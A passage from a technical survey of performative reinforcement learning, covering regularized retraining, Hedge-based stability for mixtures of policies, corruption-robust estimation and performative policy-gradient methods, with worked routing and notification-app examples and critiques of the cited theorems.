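| 0.25 | −1.6 | alternates between 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | settles at 0.556 |
| 1 | −0.4 | settles at 0.536 |
| 2 | −0.2 | settles at 0.521 |

The penalty makes retraining converge, but to a biased policy. At x = 0.556, the reward for A is still 0.056 higher than for B, so without the penalty the learner would send everyone along A. A smaller λ reduces the bias, but as λ falls towards 0.4 the limit rises only to 0.5625, so no penalty that makes retraining converge brings the limit close to 0.625.

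Small steps avoid the bias here. If the learner uses no penalty and raises x each round by half of A's advantage over B, the error shrinks by 40% per round and x converges to 0.625. It converges because the feedback is negative. Suppose instead that A is a bus line that runs more often when more people use it, and gives a reward of 0.2 + 0.8x. Then 0, 0.375 and 1 are all stable, and small steps lead to 0 or 1, depending on which side of 0.375 the learner starts. With a penalty of λ = 1, retraining reaches 0.583 from any starting point, which is not one of the three stable policies.

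### Why changed transitions are harder than changed rewards

With a single state, the service can choose any x, whatever the payoffs are. With several states, a change in the transitions also changes what the learner can achieve. The occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair, makes this precise. Mandal and colleagues count discounted visits instead of shares, so their measure d(s, a) adds up to 1/(1−γ), and the return is the sum over all state-action pairs of d(s, a) times the reward.

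Not every set of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, because visits to a state have to come from somewhere. For each state s,

visits to s = probability of starting in s + γ × (expected moves into s, given all visits)

As a constructed example, an app decides each day whether to send an active user a notification. Users start out active, and those who leave never return. Let u be the discounted number of active days with a notification and q the number without one. If a notification makes the user leave with probability 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the condition for the active state becomes

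0.19u + 0.1q = 1

The app can therefore have 10 discounted active days without notifications, 5.26 with them, or any combination on the line between these points. Suppose that a policy of daily notifications annoys users and raises their probability of leaving to 0.3. The condition becomes 0.37u + 0.1q = 1, so daily notifications yield only 2.70 active days, and no policy can achieve the 5.26 days with notifications that the learner planned for.

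The convergence proof for performative prediction compares best fits chosen from one fixed set of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the set of achievable occupancy measures depends on the environment, so the proof no longer applies.

Working with policies directly would keep the set fixed, but a policy halfway between two optimal policies may not be optimal. For example, one policy may never reach a certain state and assign a bad action to it, while the other reaches that state and acts well there. The policy halfway between them reaches the state and sometimes takes the bad action. But an average of two optimal occupancy measures is always optimal, because the return is linear in d and the achievable measures form a convex set. Mandal and colleagues use this property to prove that a stable occupancy measure exists whenever the environment's sensitivity is finite, although the proof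 gives no way to find one.

### The guarantee for regularized retraining

To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues add the penalty from the routing example to the general problem. In each round the learner observes the current rewards r and transition probabilities P, and finds the achievable occupancy measure that maximizes

sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a) − (λ/2) × sum of d(s, a)²

It then deploys the policy that, in each state, chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state. If the measure contains no visits to a state, the policy chooses an action there at random.

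Two sensitivities limit how strongly the environment can react. If two deployed occupancy measures are a distance Δ apart, the rewards may differ by at most ε_r Δ and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p Δ. All these distances are ordinary Euclidean ones. With S states, the theorem requires

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1−γ)⁴

Let μ be the right-hand side divided by λ. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable occupancy measure of the penalized problem by at most μ. This distance falls to τ or less within 2 ln(2/(τ(1−γ)))/(1−μ) rounds, which is about 30 rounds for μ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01.

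The proof avoids the moving set by switching to the dual problem, which assigns a price h(s) to each state. The best occupancy measure follows from the prices:

d(s, a) = (r(s, a) − h(s) + γ × expected price of the next state) / λ

The prices can be any real numbers, whatever the transitions are, so Mandal and colleagues can compare two environments over the same set. Changing the rewards or transitions changes the slope of the dual objective, and the objective's curvature limits how far the best prices can move in response. The penalty λ cancels out of that limit, but converting prices back into visits divides by λ, so a large enough penalty brings the two new occupancy measures closer together than the two old ones were. The derivation ignores the constraint that visits cannot be negative, so the formula is exact only if the best measure includes every action in every state.

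In the routing example, the theorem requires a much larger λ than is needed. There S is 1, γ can be 0, and ε_r is about 0.57, so the theorem requires λ to be above 13.6, although 0.4 is enough. At λ = 13.6, the limit is x = 0.504, which is almost the even split that the penalty alone would produce.

The required λ is much larger for larger problems. With 64 states and γ = 0.9, it has to exceed about 61 million times (2ε_r + 320ε_p). A large λ also weakens the guarantee on the learned policy's return. The penalty on any occupancy measure is at most λ/(2(1−γ)²), so in the final environment no policy can beat the learned one by more than that amount. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 10, so this limit is informative only if 2ε_r + 320ε_p is below roughly three billionths. Mandal and colleagues also prove that the return approaches that of the optimal policy as both sensitivities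 go to zero. These results show that a large enough penalty always works, but they help little in choosing λ for a real system.

In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) points out that the assumption of limited sensitivity is hard to verify and may fail if other agents switch abruptly between best responses. The paper studies what mixtures of policies can guarantee without this assumption.

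### Gradient steps and limited data

A learner can also take one gradient step per deployment instead of solving the whole problem. It moves the occupancy measure in the direction r − λd, scaled by a step size η, and then replaces the result with the nearest achievable measure. This projection is necessary because even the previous round's measure may no longer be achievable.

The convergence theorem for this method sets η = 1/λ. At that step size, the gradient step is the same as full retraining, because the solution of the penalized problem is the achievable measure nearest to r/λ. The theorem therefore gives a second set of conditions for full retraining. The required λ grows with 1/(1−γ)² instead of 1/(1−γ)⁴, but ε_p has to be below a cutoff that increasing λ doesn't raise. With 64 states and γ = 0.9, that cutoff is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

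Both methods assume that the learner knows the new rewards and transitions exactly. In practice it has only the data that its deployed policy collects. If the policy rarely takes an action, the learner has little evidence about what that action would now achieve, just as a lender has no evidence about whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume overlap, meaning that for every state and action, the number of visits under the best measure in the new environment is at most a fixed multiple of the number under the deployed policy.

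The learner then replaces the exact problem with an estimate based on its samples. The estimate combines the occupancy measure and the Lagrange multipliers in one function, the Lagrangian, which the learner maximizes over the measure and minimizes over the multipliers. It weights each sample by the candidate measure's visits divided by the deployed policy's visits, to correct for the data having come from the deployed policy. The guarantee requires twice the penalty, and the number of samples per round grows as 1/τ⁴, where τ is the allowed distance from the stable measure, so halving τ takes 16 times as much data.

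### The grid-world experiment

Mandal and colleagues tested these methods in a simulated grid in which several agents steer one actor towards a goal. A principal agent chooses a direction in each cell. The other agents, the followers, can override it by majority vote, but each receives a penalty of 0.05 for intervening. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.01 for an ordinary cell and −0.5 for a hazardous one. Each follower plans with its own altered map, in which every cell except the start and goal had a 30% chance of being redrawn at random, so some interventions are unnecessary or harmful.

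Each time the principal retrains, the followers respond to its new policy. Their response changes the principal's environment, because it determines where a chosen direction leads. A parameter β controls how sharply the followers prefer the action they consider best. At a low β they respond gradually to policy changes, while at a high β a small change can make them switch actions.

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, retraining failed to converge at β = 200. At β = 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and increasing λ further made it converge faster. Gradient ascent converged for small step sizes η but diverged for large ones. It was fastest near η = 1/λ, where it coincides with full retraining.

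With limited data, the principal observed trajectories of up to 100 steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs. More trajectories brought the policies closer to a stable one. With 500 or 1,000 trajectories, solving the estimated Lagrangian worked better than estimating the rewards and transitions and then planning with them.

The results support the theory's main qualitative claims about smooth responses and strong penalties. But the main measure of success was how little the occupancy measure changed between rounds, so the experiment doesn't show how much return the principal lost because of the penalty. The followers' response rule is also smooth by design.

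### Environments that shift gradually

People often adapt to a new policy over several rounds. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the next rewards and transitions depend on the previous ones as well as on the deployed policy, much as a transition map does for data. If the learner keeps the same policy, the environment approaches a limit. A policy is stable if it is the best one for the limiting environment it produces.

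The theory of populations with memory used one number, ε, to bound both the reaction to the model and the carry-over from the past. Rank and colleagues bound the two separately, using ι for the effect of a policy change within one round and ε for only the carry-over. They compare plain retraining and delayed retraining with a new schedule, mixed delayed retraining. Delayed retraining updates the policy only every k rounds and learns from the last of them. Mixed delayed retraining also waits k rounds but learns from all of them, taking v times as many samples from each round as from the one before.

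With v = 2 and k = 3, the mixed schedule might use 100, 200 and 400 samples. Recent samples represent the limiting environment better, but including older ones reduces the noise.

For delayed retraining, the penalty needed is proportional to the policy's long-run effect, ι/(1−ε). The bound on the penalty for plain retraining has no factor of ι, so delaying helps most when the policy has a weak effect in each round but the effect persists. If the learner observes the environment exactly, delaying also reduces the number of retrainings. At ε = 0.9, the bound on that number is roughly 20 times as high for plain retraining, though plain retraining may still need fewer rounds in total. With finite samples and the same λ, the bound on samples per round for delayed retraining is (1−ε)⁴ times the bound for plain retraining, or one ten-thousandth of it at ε = 0.9.

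The mixed schedule has the same guarantee as delayed retraining but spreads the samples over the k rounds. The theorem requires v to exceed 1/ε. At ε = 0.9, the learner could choose v = 1.2 and k = 10, and the last round would then supply the most samples, but only a fifth of the total. If ε is small, v must be large, and nearly all the samples still come from the last round.

These comparisons concern sufficient conditions, so they don't prove that plain retraining needs the larger penalty or the extra data. Old data can even help it converge, as they did in the one-dimensional model with a strongly negative gain.

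Rank and colleagues tested the methods in a two-agent version of the grid world in which the second agent moved only a share δ of the way towards its new response each round. Mixed delayed retraining with k = 3 settled fastest at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.15, and its results varied least over 20 runs. It retrained a third as often as plain retraining but used more samples each time, which probably explains much of its advantage. They measured each run's distance from the average of its own last ten occupancy measures, so the comparison shows how quickly a method settles, not how good its final policy is.

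### Environments with many states

The guarantees above weaken as the number of states grows, so they are useless for a recommender whose states are detailed user histories. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) describes each combination of state and action by D known features, such as a user's age and a video's length, and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. A new policy can change the unknown coefficients but not the features.

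The learner now penalizes the squared totals of the features over all visits instead of the squared visits themselves. If two occupancy measures have the same feature totals, this penalty, unlike the earlier one, cannot distinguish between them, and the objective no longer has curvature in every direction. Retraining could then settle on a measure that has the same totals as the stable one but differs from it. Mandal and Radanović rule this out by assuming that the feature totals of any two achievable measures differ by at least a fixed fraction of the distance between the measures.

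The curvature of the dual problem is no longer guaranteed either, so the result needs a different proof. The new proof bounds each round's error by a combination of the errors in the previous two rounds, and shows that the errors still shrink at a linear rate if the penalty λ is large enough and the transitions are not too sensitive. The original theorem allows any finite sensitivity if λ is large enough. Here the limit on the transitions' sensitivity does not depend on λ, so a strong reaction in the transitions can invalidate the guarantee at every λ.

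Mandal and Radanović calculate that their result lowers the required penalty by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1−γ)³ in the tabular case with S states. With 64 states and γ = 0.9, that factor is 512,000, although the constants and the conditions on sensitivity also differ.

The bound on the number of samples per round grows as D⁵/τ⁴, where D is the number of features, so doubling the number of features multiplies it by 32. It doesn't depend on the number of states, even if a platform has a million possible user histories. The bound requires the deployed policy to cover the feature directions that matter for the best policy, but not to visit every state. The designers of a real recommender also have to choose features for which the linear assumption holds both before and after users react.

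### Corrupted data

The data may contain false records as well as noise. Attackers can create fake accounts to influence a recommender, or feed a chatbot abusive messages. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) assumes that an adversary can replace a limited share of the samples with arbitrary ones. In the main analysis, the adversary changes the recorded reward and next state but not the original state or action.

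A single extreme reward can distort an average. Suppose five rewards are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 100. Their mean is 20.4, far above all but one of them. Pollatos and colleagues instead find the median, discard the values furthest from it and average the rest. Discarding one value in five gives 0.5 in this example.

The algorithm applies this method separately to each state-action pair's gradients, which it needs to solve the estimated Lagrangian. An ordinary average is enough for the gradients with respect to the Lagrange multipliers, because a false next state can change these gradients only by a limited amount. After each retraining, the learner adds a small constant to every entry of the occupancy measure so that the next policy keeps trying every action.

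With enough rounds and a large enough penalty, the final policy is approximately stable. Part of the error bound comes from corrupted data and is proportional to the square root of the corrupted share. Reducing that share from 4% to 1% halves this part, but collecting more data with the same corrupted share doesn't remove it. Pollatos and colleagues leave open whether a better method could reduce the error further.

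They tested the algorithm on an 8 × 8 grid with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 trajectories per round. When 1% of the samples were corrupt, larger false rewards made retraining with ordinary averages oscillate more widely but hardly affected the robust version. A larger share of corrupt samples made both versions worse.

In this experiment, a cell's reward depended on how often the policy visited it, but the transitions stayed fixed. The set of achievable occupancy measures therefore did not change, so the experiment provides little evidence about the difficulty that distinguishes performative reinforcement learning from performative prediction. It used λ = 0.001, whereas the original theorem would require a λ of tens of billions or more in this environment, which is another indication of how conservative the theorem's penalty is.

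All three extensions, like the original method, are designed to find a stable policy. Chen and Huang (2025) emphasize in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that such a policy can remain a fixed distance from the optimal one however long the learner retrains.

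## Stability in reinforcement learning without a sensitivity assumption

Regularized retraining is guaranteed to converge only if the environment reacts smoothly to the policy. In prediction, Farina and Perdomo avoided such conditions by drawing each deployed model from a mixture. Mandal studies the same idea in reinforcement learning, where the learner draws a policy from the mixture at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends. The environment reacts to the policy drawn. Without any limit on that reaction, mixtures guarantee only a weaker kind of stability.

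### Local and global stability

The stronger kind compares the deployed policies with every alternative. The global gap of a mixture is

(highest average return of any single policy in the environments that the deployed policies produced) − (average return of the deployed policies, each in its own environment)

This is the stability gap from prediction, with returns in place of losses. A mixture is globally stable to within τ if its global gap is at most τ.

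A standard result, the performance difference lemma, splits this comparison by state. For a deployed policy π and an alternative π′ in the same environment,

return of π′ − return of π = (1/(1−γ)) × sum over states s of d′(s) × adv(s)

Here d′(s) is the discounted share of time that the learner would spend in state s under π′. The advantage adv(s) is how much the learner would gain by choosing one action in s according to π′ and then following π again.

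The local gap uses the same formula but replaces d′(s) with d(s), the share of time that the deployed policy π spends in s, then averages over the mixture and takes the best alternative. Mistakes in states that π never reaches therefore don't count, even if π′ would spend most of its time there. Mandal shows that a single policy with a local gap of zero is a stationary point, meaning that, to a first approximation, no small change to it would raise its return in the environment it produced, although a large change might.

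### Weighted per-state Hedge

Local stability needs no assumption about the environment. The algorithm that achieves it runs a separate copy of Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm, in every state. All actions start with equal probability. In each round, the learner deploys its policy, measures the environment that results, and updates

new probability of a in s ∝ old probability × exp(η × d(s) × Q(s, a))

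where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the deployed policy. The final mixture draws each of the T deployed policies with equal probability.

For example, suppose two actions are equally likely in some state, their Q values are 5 and 3, and η is 1. The update raises the better action's probability to about 0.60 if the policy spends 20% of its time in that state, but only to 0.505 if it spends 1%.

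The weight d(s) makes each copy's regret match its state's contribution to the local gap. Ordinary Hedge would limit the sum of the unweighted advantages, but the weighted sum could still grow if the frequency of visits to the state changes between rounds. Suppose an alternative's advantage in some state alternates between 1 and −1, so it averages zero. If the environment's dynamics make the deployed policy visit that state 90% of the time in the good rounds and 10% in the bad ones, the weighted advantage averages 0.4.

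With S states, K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the gains in state s are at most d(s)/(1−γ). Hedge's regret bound depends on the squares of these maximum gains. Since the shares d(s) add up to 1 in each round, their squares add up to at most 1. Summing the regret bounds over all states gives

local gap ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × (S ln K/(ηT) + η/(8(1−γ)²))

and the best step size reduces this to

local gap ≤ √(S ln K/(2T)) / (1−γ)²

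As in prediction, this holds however abruptly the environment reacts. Mandal also extends it to several learners.

The rate is slow. With 64 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, it takes about 444,000 deployments to guarantee a local gap of 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible return. The mixture then contains as many policies as there were deployments, and Mandal leaves open when fewer would be enough.

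A second version of the algorithm estimates d and Q from trajectories that stop at a random time. To estimate Q, the learner has to start trajectories from chosen states and actions while the environment stays as the deployed policy made it. This is possible in a simulator, but a recommender system can't put its users in a chosen state.

### The survival chain

Mandal uses an example called the survival chain to show that local stability can leave a large global gap. The process passes through H stages, and in each one the learner chooses action 1 or action 2. In environment A, action 1 always leads to the next stage, while action 2 does so with probability 1 − 2ε and otherwise ends in failure. (This ε is unrelated to sensitivity.) In environment B, the two actions swap roles. A process that survives every stage earns a reward of 1 per step from then on, and a failed one earns nothing. The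 environment becomes whichever of the two gives the deployed policy the lower return, or A if the returns are equal.

With two stages, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a wrong action means certain failure, and a policy's return is 8.1 times its chance of surviving both stages. If the policy chooses action 1 with probability y₁ in the first stage and y₂ in the second, that chance is y₁y₂ in environment A and (1−y₁)(1−y₂) in environment B. The product of these chances is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. Therefore, no deployed policy can return more than 2.025.

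Now consider two alternatives, always choosing action 1 and always choosing action 2. In either environment, one of them returns 8.1 and the other returns 0. Whatever share of the deployments leads to environment A, the better alternative averages at least 4.05. The global gap of every mixture is therefore at least 4.05 − 2.025 = 2.025, a quarter of the largest possible value. Mandal's general lower bound is simpler but looser:

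global gap ≥ γᴴ/(16(1−γ)) × min(1, ε²H²)

It gives about 0.51 in this case.

The table shows the gaps, calculated from the definitions, for four choices in the two-stage chain.

| Deployed | Environment | Average return | Local gap | Global gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 2 | A | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.5 | A | 2.025 | 4.05 | 6.075 |
| Equal mixture of probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 | B and A | 1.945 | 0.079 | 2.105 |
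| Equal mixture of probabilities 0.501 and 0.499 | B and A | 2.017 | 0.008 | 2.033 |

The mixtures in the last two rows follow Mandal's proof, in which the two probabilities approach 0.5. As they do, the local gap approaches zero, but the global gap can't fall below 2.025. (The paper's formula gives larger values for the local gap because it doesn't discount visits and it counts the two end states, but these values also approach zero.) Weighted Hedge with small steps also ends up near these mixtures, because whenever it starts to favour one action, the environment makes the other safe and the next updates move it back.

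The first row is a worse case. Always choosing action 2 produces environment A, where the process fails at once. Switching to action 1 in the first stage alone doesn't help, because the policy would still fail in the second. The second stage doesn't count towards the local gap, because the policy never reaches it. The policy is therefore exactly locally stable, even though it has the lowest possible return and switching to action 1 in both stages would return 8.1 in the same environment.

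Mandal used the language model Fable 5 to generate the survival chain, and the two-stage case is simple enough to check by hand.

### Why randomizing is not enough

Stable mixtures exist in prediction because the loss is convex. In the minimax argument that Farina and Perdomo use, an opponent may choose a mixture of comparison models. The learner can respond by deploying the average of these models, because with a convex loss, the average model's loss on any data is no higher than the models' average loss.

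This answer fails in the survival chain. If the opponent mixes the two constant policies equally, the mixture survives half the time in either environment. Averaging their action probabilities instead gives a policy that flips a coin at each stage, which survives only a quarter of the time. With a single stage, the return is linear in the policy, so this loss doesn't occur and the local and global gaps coincide. With ten stages, a deployed policy survives with probability at most 1/1,024, while the two constant policies still average one half.

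Averaging occupancy measures preserves the average return in a fixed environment, a fact used in the theory of regularized retraining. But the policy that produces the averaged measure depends on the environment. The learner would have to flip a coin in the first stage, then choose action 1 in the second if the environment is A and action 2 if it is B. Each policy, once deployed, produces the other environment, where its return is zero.

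No-regret learning is similarly difficult. Mandal cites earlier results showing that low regret is computationally hard to achieve when transitions change adversarially, and that limited feedback can also make it statistically hard.

### When transitions stay within a range

A global guarantee is possible if the policy can move the transition probabilities by only a limited amount. Mandal's bounded transition range assumption requires a fixed set of reference probabilities such that, for every deployed policy and every state-action pair, the absolute differences between the actual and reference probabilities add up to at most ε_P. The transitions may still jump within this range, so the assumption is weaker than limited sensitivity. It does not limit how the rewards respond to the policy.

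In the notification app, suppose the policy can move a notified user's chance of leaving between 0.1 and 0.3. If the reference chance of leaving is 0.2, the probabilities of leaving and staying each differ from their reference values by at most 0.1, so ε_P is 0.2.

The learner now runs Hedge in every state without the weight, multiplying each action's probability by exp(ηQ(s, a)). With a suitable step size, the resulting mixture satisfies

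global gap ≤ √(ln K/(2T)) / (1−γ)² + γε_P/(1−γ)³

The first term goes to zero as the number of deployments grows, but the second is a floor that doesn't depend on T.

The proof starts from the regret bound in each state, which limits the total unweighted advantage of any alternative. If the transitions never changed, the alternative would visit each state as often in one round as in any other. The weights in the performance difference lemma would then be constant, so the same bound would hold for the weighted sum. When the transitions change, the alternative's visits differ from those under the reference probabilities by at most γε_P/(1−γ) in total. Each advantage is at most 1/(1−γ), and the lemma contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ), which gives the floor.

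If only the rewards react, ε_P is zero and the floor disappears. As in prediction, mixtures then achieve global stability for any response of the rewards, even a discontinuous one. The failure in the survival chain comes entirely from the transitions.

When transitions react to the policy, the guarantee is weak over long horizons. At γ = 0.9 the floor is 900ε_P, while no return exceeds 10. The bound is informative only when ε_P is below about 0.011, so the policy can shift only slightly more than half a percent of the probability away from the reference. In the notification example, the floor would be 180. The version that learns from sampled trajectories has a floor three times as high.

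No single algorithm is known to have both guarantees, so for now the learner has to choose which kind of stability to aim for. Weighted Hedge learns slowly in states that the deployed policy rarely visits. An alternative policy might spend most of its time in those states, and the global gap would include that policy's full advantage. Unweighted Hedge learns equally fast in every state, but its regret bound doesn't control the local gap when how often the deployed policy visits each state changes from round to round. Mandal leaves open whether one algorithm could achieve both guarantees.

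### The hidden action

To show that some floor is unavoidable, Mandal constructs a problem with a single decision among K actions. Success earns a reward of 1 per step from then on, and failure earns nothing. One hidden action succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε if the deployed policy chooses it less than half the time, and 1/2 − ε otherwise. Every other action succeeds with probability 1/2. The bounded transition range assumption holds with ε_P = 2ε.

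The learner sees only trajectories from the environments its own policies produce. Under any policy, at most two actions can have probability 1/2 or more, so a learner that doesn't know the hidden action will almost always choose it less than half the time. In the resulting environments, always choosing the hidden action would succeed more often. Telling a success rate of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² trials, and the learner may have to test all K actions.

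The theorem turns this into a bound. If there are at least 20 actions, ε_P is at most 1/2 and the learner has at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories, then for some choice of the hidden action its expected global gap is at least

γε_P / (8(1−γ))

With 2,400 actions, ε_P = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, for example, 10,000 trajectories are not enough to guarantee an expected gap below 0.11.

Mandal concludes that the floor for unweighted Hedge is unavoidable up to a factor of order 1/(1−γ)². The theorem supports this only while data are scarce. A learner that has identified the hidden action can choose it exactly half the time in half of its deployments and slightly less often in the rest. The hidden action then succeeds half the time on average, like all the others, and the learner can make the global gap arbitrarily small.

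In the survival chain, some gap remains even with unlimited data, but for small ε_P this minimum gap shrinks with the square of ε_P. At γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, every mixture has a global gap of at least 0.005 on a chain with 20 stages, whereas the guarantee for unweighted Hedge allows a gap of 9. The unavoidable gap with unlimited data could therefore be far smaller than this bound.

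## Policies optimized for the environment they create

Even a globally stable policy can be a poor choice, because stability only compares it with alternatives in an environment that already exists. In the routing example, route A's reward is 1 − 0.8x and route B's is 0.5. The stable share of drivers on A, x = 0.625, makes the two equal, so the service gains nothing from having route A at all. The return for any x is

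x(1 − 0.8x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 + 0.5x − 0.8x²

The average reward is highest at x = 0.3125, where it is about 0.578 and route A gives 0.75. The optimal policy isn't stable, because A gives a higher reward than B and retraining would send everyone along A.

### The two parts of the gradient

A learner can find the optimal policy by following the slope of its return, as long as the slope includes the environment's reaction. In the routing example the slope is 0.5 − 1.6x, which splits into

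(0.5 − 0.8x) + (−0.8x)

The first part is A's advantage over B at the current rewards. The second is the congestion that extra drivers cause for those already on A. A learner that follows only the first part in small steps reaches the stable policy. At that policy the first part is zero but the second is −0.5, so a learner that uses both keeps reducing x until the two parts cancel at x = 0.3125.

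The same split exists in prediction. If p(z; θ) is the probability of data point z when θ is deployed, the performative risk is the sum of p(z; θ) × loss(z; θ) over all z. Since θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives

slope of the risk = average slope of the loss + average of (loss × slope of log p(z; θ))

Both averages are over data from D(θ). The slope of log p is called the score function, which is unrelated to credit scores. It appears because the slope of p equals p times the slope of log p, which turns the second sum into an average that the learner can estimate from samples. The second part corresponds to steering, and greedy deployment uses only the first.

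In the one-dimensional model, suppose outcomes are normally distributed with mean m = a + bθ. Under squared loss, the first part of the slope is −2(m − θ) and the second is 2b(m − θ). In the runaway case, where a = 1 and b = 1.2, these are −2 and 2.4 at θ = 0. Descending the first part alone would raise the prediction, while descending the full slope, 0.4, lowers it towards the optimum at −5. Descent on the full slope converges for any step size below 25.

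But the learner has to know b. If it used 0.9 instead of 1.2, the sum would have the wrong sign and the prediction would move away from −5.

The risk can also have several local minima, so gradient descent may converge to one that is not the global minimum. Chen and Huang note that the methods proven to find the optimal model in performative prediction rely on strong assumptions. The loss must be convex enough to outweigh the shift in the data, and the data must respond to the model in a restricted way, for example only by shifting and rescaling.

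### Rewards and transitions that react

In reinforcement learning, the policy affects the return through the actions it chooses, the rewards and the transitions. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, apply the product rule to whole trajectories. The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the actions and the transitions, so the slope of the return is the average, over trajectories, of the sum over time steps t of γᵗ times

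adv(s, a) × slope of log π(a|s) + γV(s′) × slope of log P(s′|s, a) + slope of r(s, a)

Here adv(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s, and V(s′) is the return from the next state s′ onwards. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, and the other two come from the policy's effect on the environment.

The paper's theorem has adv(s, a) in place of γV(s′), which must be a mistake. The advantage doesn't depend on the next state, and the slopes of log P average to zero over the possible next states because the probabilities of those states always add up to 1, so the transition term as printed is zero on average. Chen and Huang's formula for the effect of each transition probability has the correct weight.

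In a constructed example of the notification app, an active day is worth 1 with a notification and 0.3 without one, and γ is 0.9. If the app sends notifications with probability y, a notified user leaves with probability 0.1 + 0.2y.

The stable policy is y ≈ 0.80, with a return of 3, which the app could also get by never sending notifications. This policy sends 2.79 discounted notifications per user. Raising y by 0.01 makes a user 0.002 more likely to leave after each notification, and each departure loses the app γV = 2.7, so the return falls by about 0.015. The optimal policy is y ≈ 0.30, with a return of 3.56. The learner would stop at the stable policy if it used the printed formula, because all advantages are zero there.

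The algorithm itself avoids this problem. It estimates the advantage from the rewards that actually followed, and these do depend on the next state.

### Performative Policy Gradient

The analysis of the algorithm starts from a performative version of the performance difference lemma. When the learner replaces an old policy with a new one, and each faces its own environment, the return changes by 1/(1−γ) times the average of

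advantage + change in reward + γ × change in the expected value of the next state

The advantage is measured under the old policy and averaged over the states and actions that the new policy would visit in the old environment. For the switch from the stable to the optimal routing policy, the advantage is zero. The whole gain of 0.078 comes from route A, whose reward rises by 0.25 for the 31.25% of drivers who take it.

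The policy has a parameter for every state and action, and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter (a softmax policy). In each round, the learner:

1. Deploys the policy and collects a batch of trajectories.
2. Estimates advantages by subtracting a fitted average return for each state from the observed returns.
3. Estimates the three terms of the slope and takes a step uphill.
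4. Refits the average returns to the new data.

The second and third terms require a formula for how transitions and rewards depend on the policy. One version of the algorithm also adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for choosing actions more randomly.

The convergence theorem assumes that rewards lie between −R and R and that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy. Let L_r and L_P be the most that they can change per unit change in the policy. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy and the learner's policy would visit any state-action pair, so C is at least 1. With S states and K actions, after a number of rounds proportional to

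SK²C² / (τ²(1−γ)³)

the best policy found so far is within τ of the optimal return, plus an error of up to

√2 (1 + C)(L_r + L_P R) / (1−γ)²

More rounds don't reduce this second error. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, it is at least 283(L_r + L_P), while no two returns can differ by more than 20. The theorem is therefore informative only if L_r + L_P is below about 0.07. A second theorem, for a specific family of transition probabilities, leaves an error of the same order as the returns. The paper claims that the algorithm converges to optimal policies, but its theorems prove less than that.

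The theorems don't show that the new algorithm outperforms retraining either. If the old policy in the lemma is stable, the advantage term can't be positive. The other two terms then limit the gap between that policy's return and the optimal return to (L_r + γL_P R/(1−γ))/(1−γ), which is smaller than the new algorithm's remaining error.

The evidence for the algorithm is therefore experimental. Basu and colleagues ran each method for 1,000 rounds with 20 random seeds on an 8 × 8 version of the grid world, with one follower, γ = 0.9 and 100 trajectories per round. Their algorithm reached a value of about 18, or 11 with the entropy bonus. The finite-sample retraining of Mandal and colleagues and mixed delayed retraining both stayed near 0.

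A value of 18 can't be a discounted return in the environment as described. The largest reward or cost listed for any cell is 0.5, and at γ = 0.9 even a reward of 1 at every step would add up to only 10. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the size of the gain is unclear. The new algorithm also hadn't settled. Its occupancy measure was still changing by about 0.01 per round, compared with less than 10⁻¹⁴ for finite-sample retraining.

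### The zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe method

Chen and Huang's method measures the returns of slightly altered policies, like the two-model comparison in prediction, so it doesn't need a formula for the environment's reaction. It is called "zeroth-order" because it measures only returns, not slopes. In the routing example, the service could try x = 0.675 and x = 0.575 in place of 0.625. Once traffic has adjusted, the returns are 0.473 and 0.523. The difference of −0.05, divided by the 0.1 between the two policies, gives a slope of −0.5. This slope includes the effect of congestion, which the service never had to model.

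With many states and actions, each round works as follows:

1. Draw N random directions in which to change the action probabilities, so that the changes in each state add up to zero.
2. For each direction, deploy the current policy shifted by a small distance δ one way and then the other, and measure both returns.
3. Combine the differences into an estimate of the slope.
4. In each state, find the action with the highest estimated slope. Construct a target policy that gives every other action a small minimum probability Δ and this action the rest.
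5. Move the current policy a fixed fraction of the way to the target.

The last two steps are the Frank-Wolfe part. In the routing example, if Δ is 0.01 and the fraction is a tenth, the first round moves x from 0.625 to 0.5635. The minimum Δ allows the method to alter policies without making any probability negative. It also keeps the slope finite, because the method maximizes the return plus an entropy bonus of strength λ, and the bonus's slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero.

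A learner that follows the slope can still end up at the lower of two peaks. In the earlier bus line example, the reward of 0.2 + 0.8x rises with use, and the return is 0.5 − 0.3x + 0.8x², with peaks at x = 0 and x = 1. From any start below 0.1875, the learner ends at 0 with a return of 0.5, half of what it would get at 1. Following the full slope is still better than following only its first part, which gave a cutoff of 0.375. An entropy bonus with λ = 0.4 leaves a single peak at x = 0.956, where the return, excluding the bonus, is 0.94.

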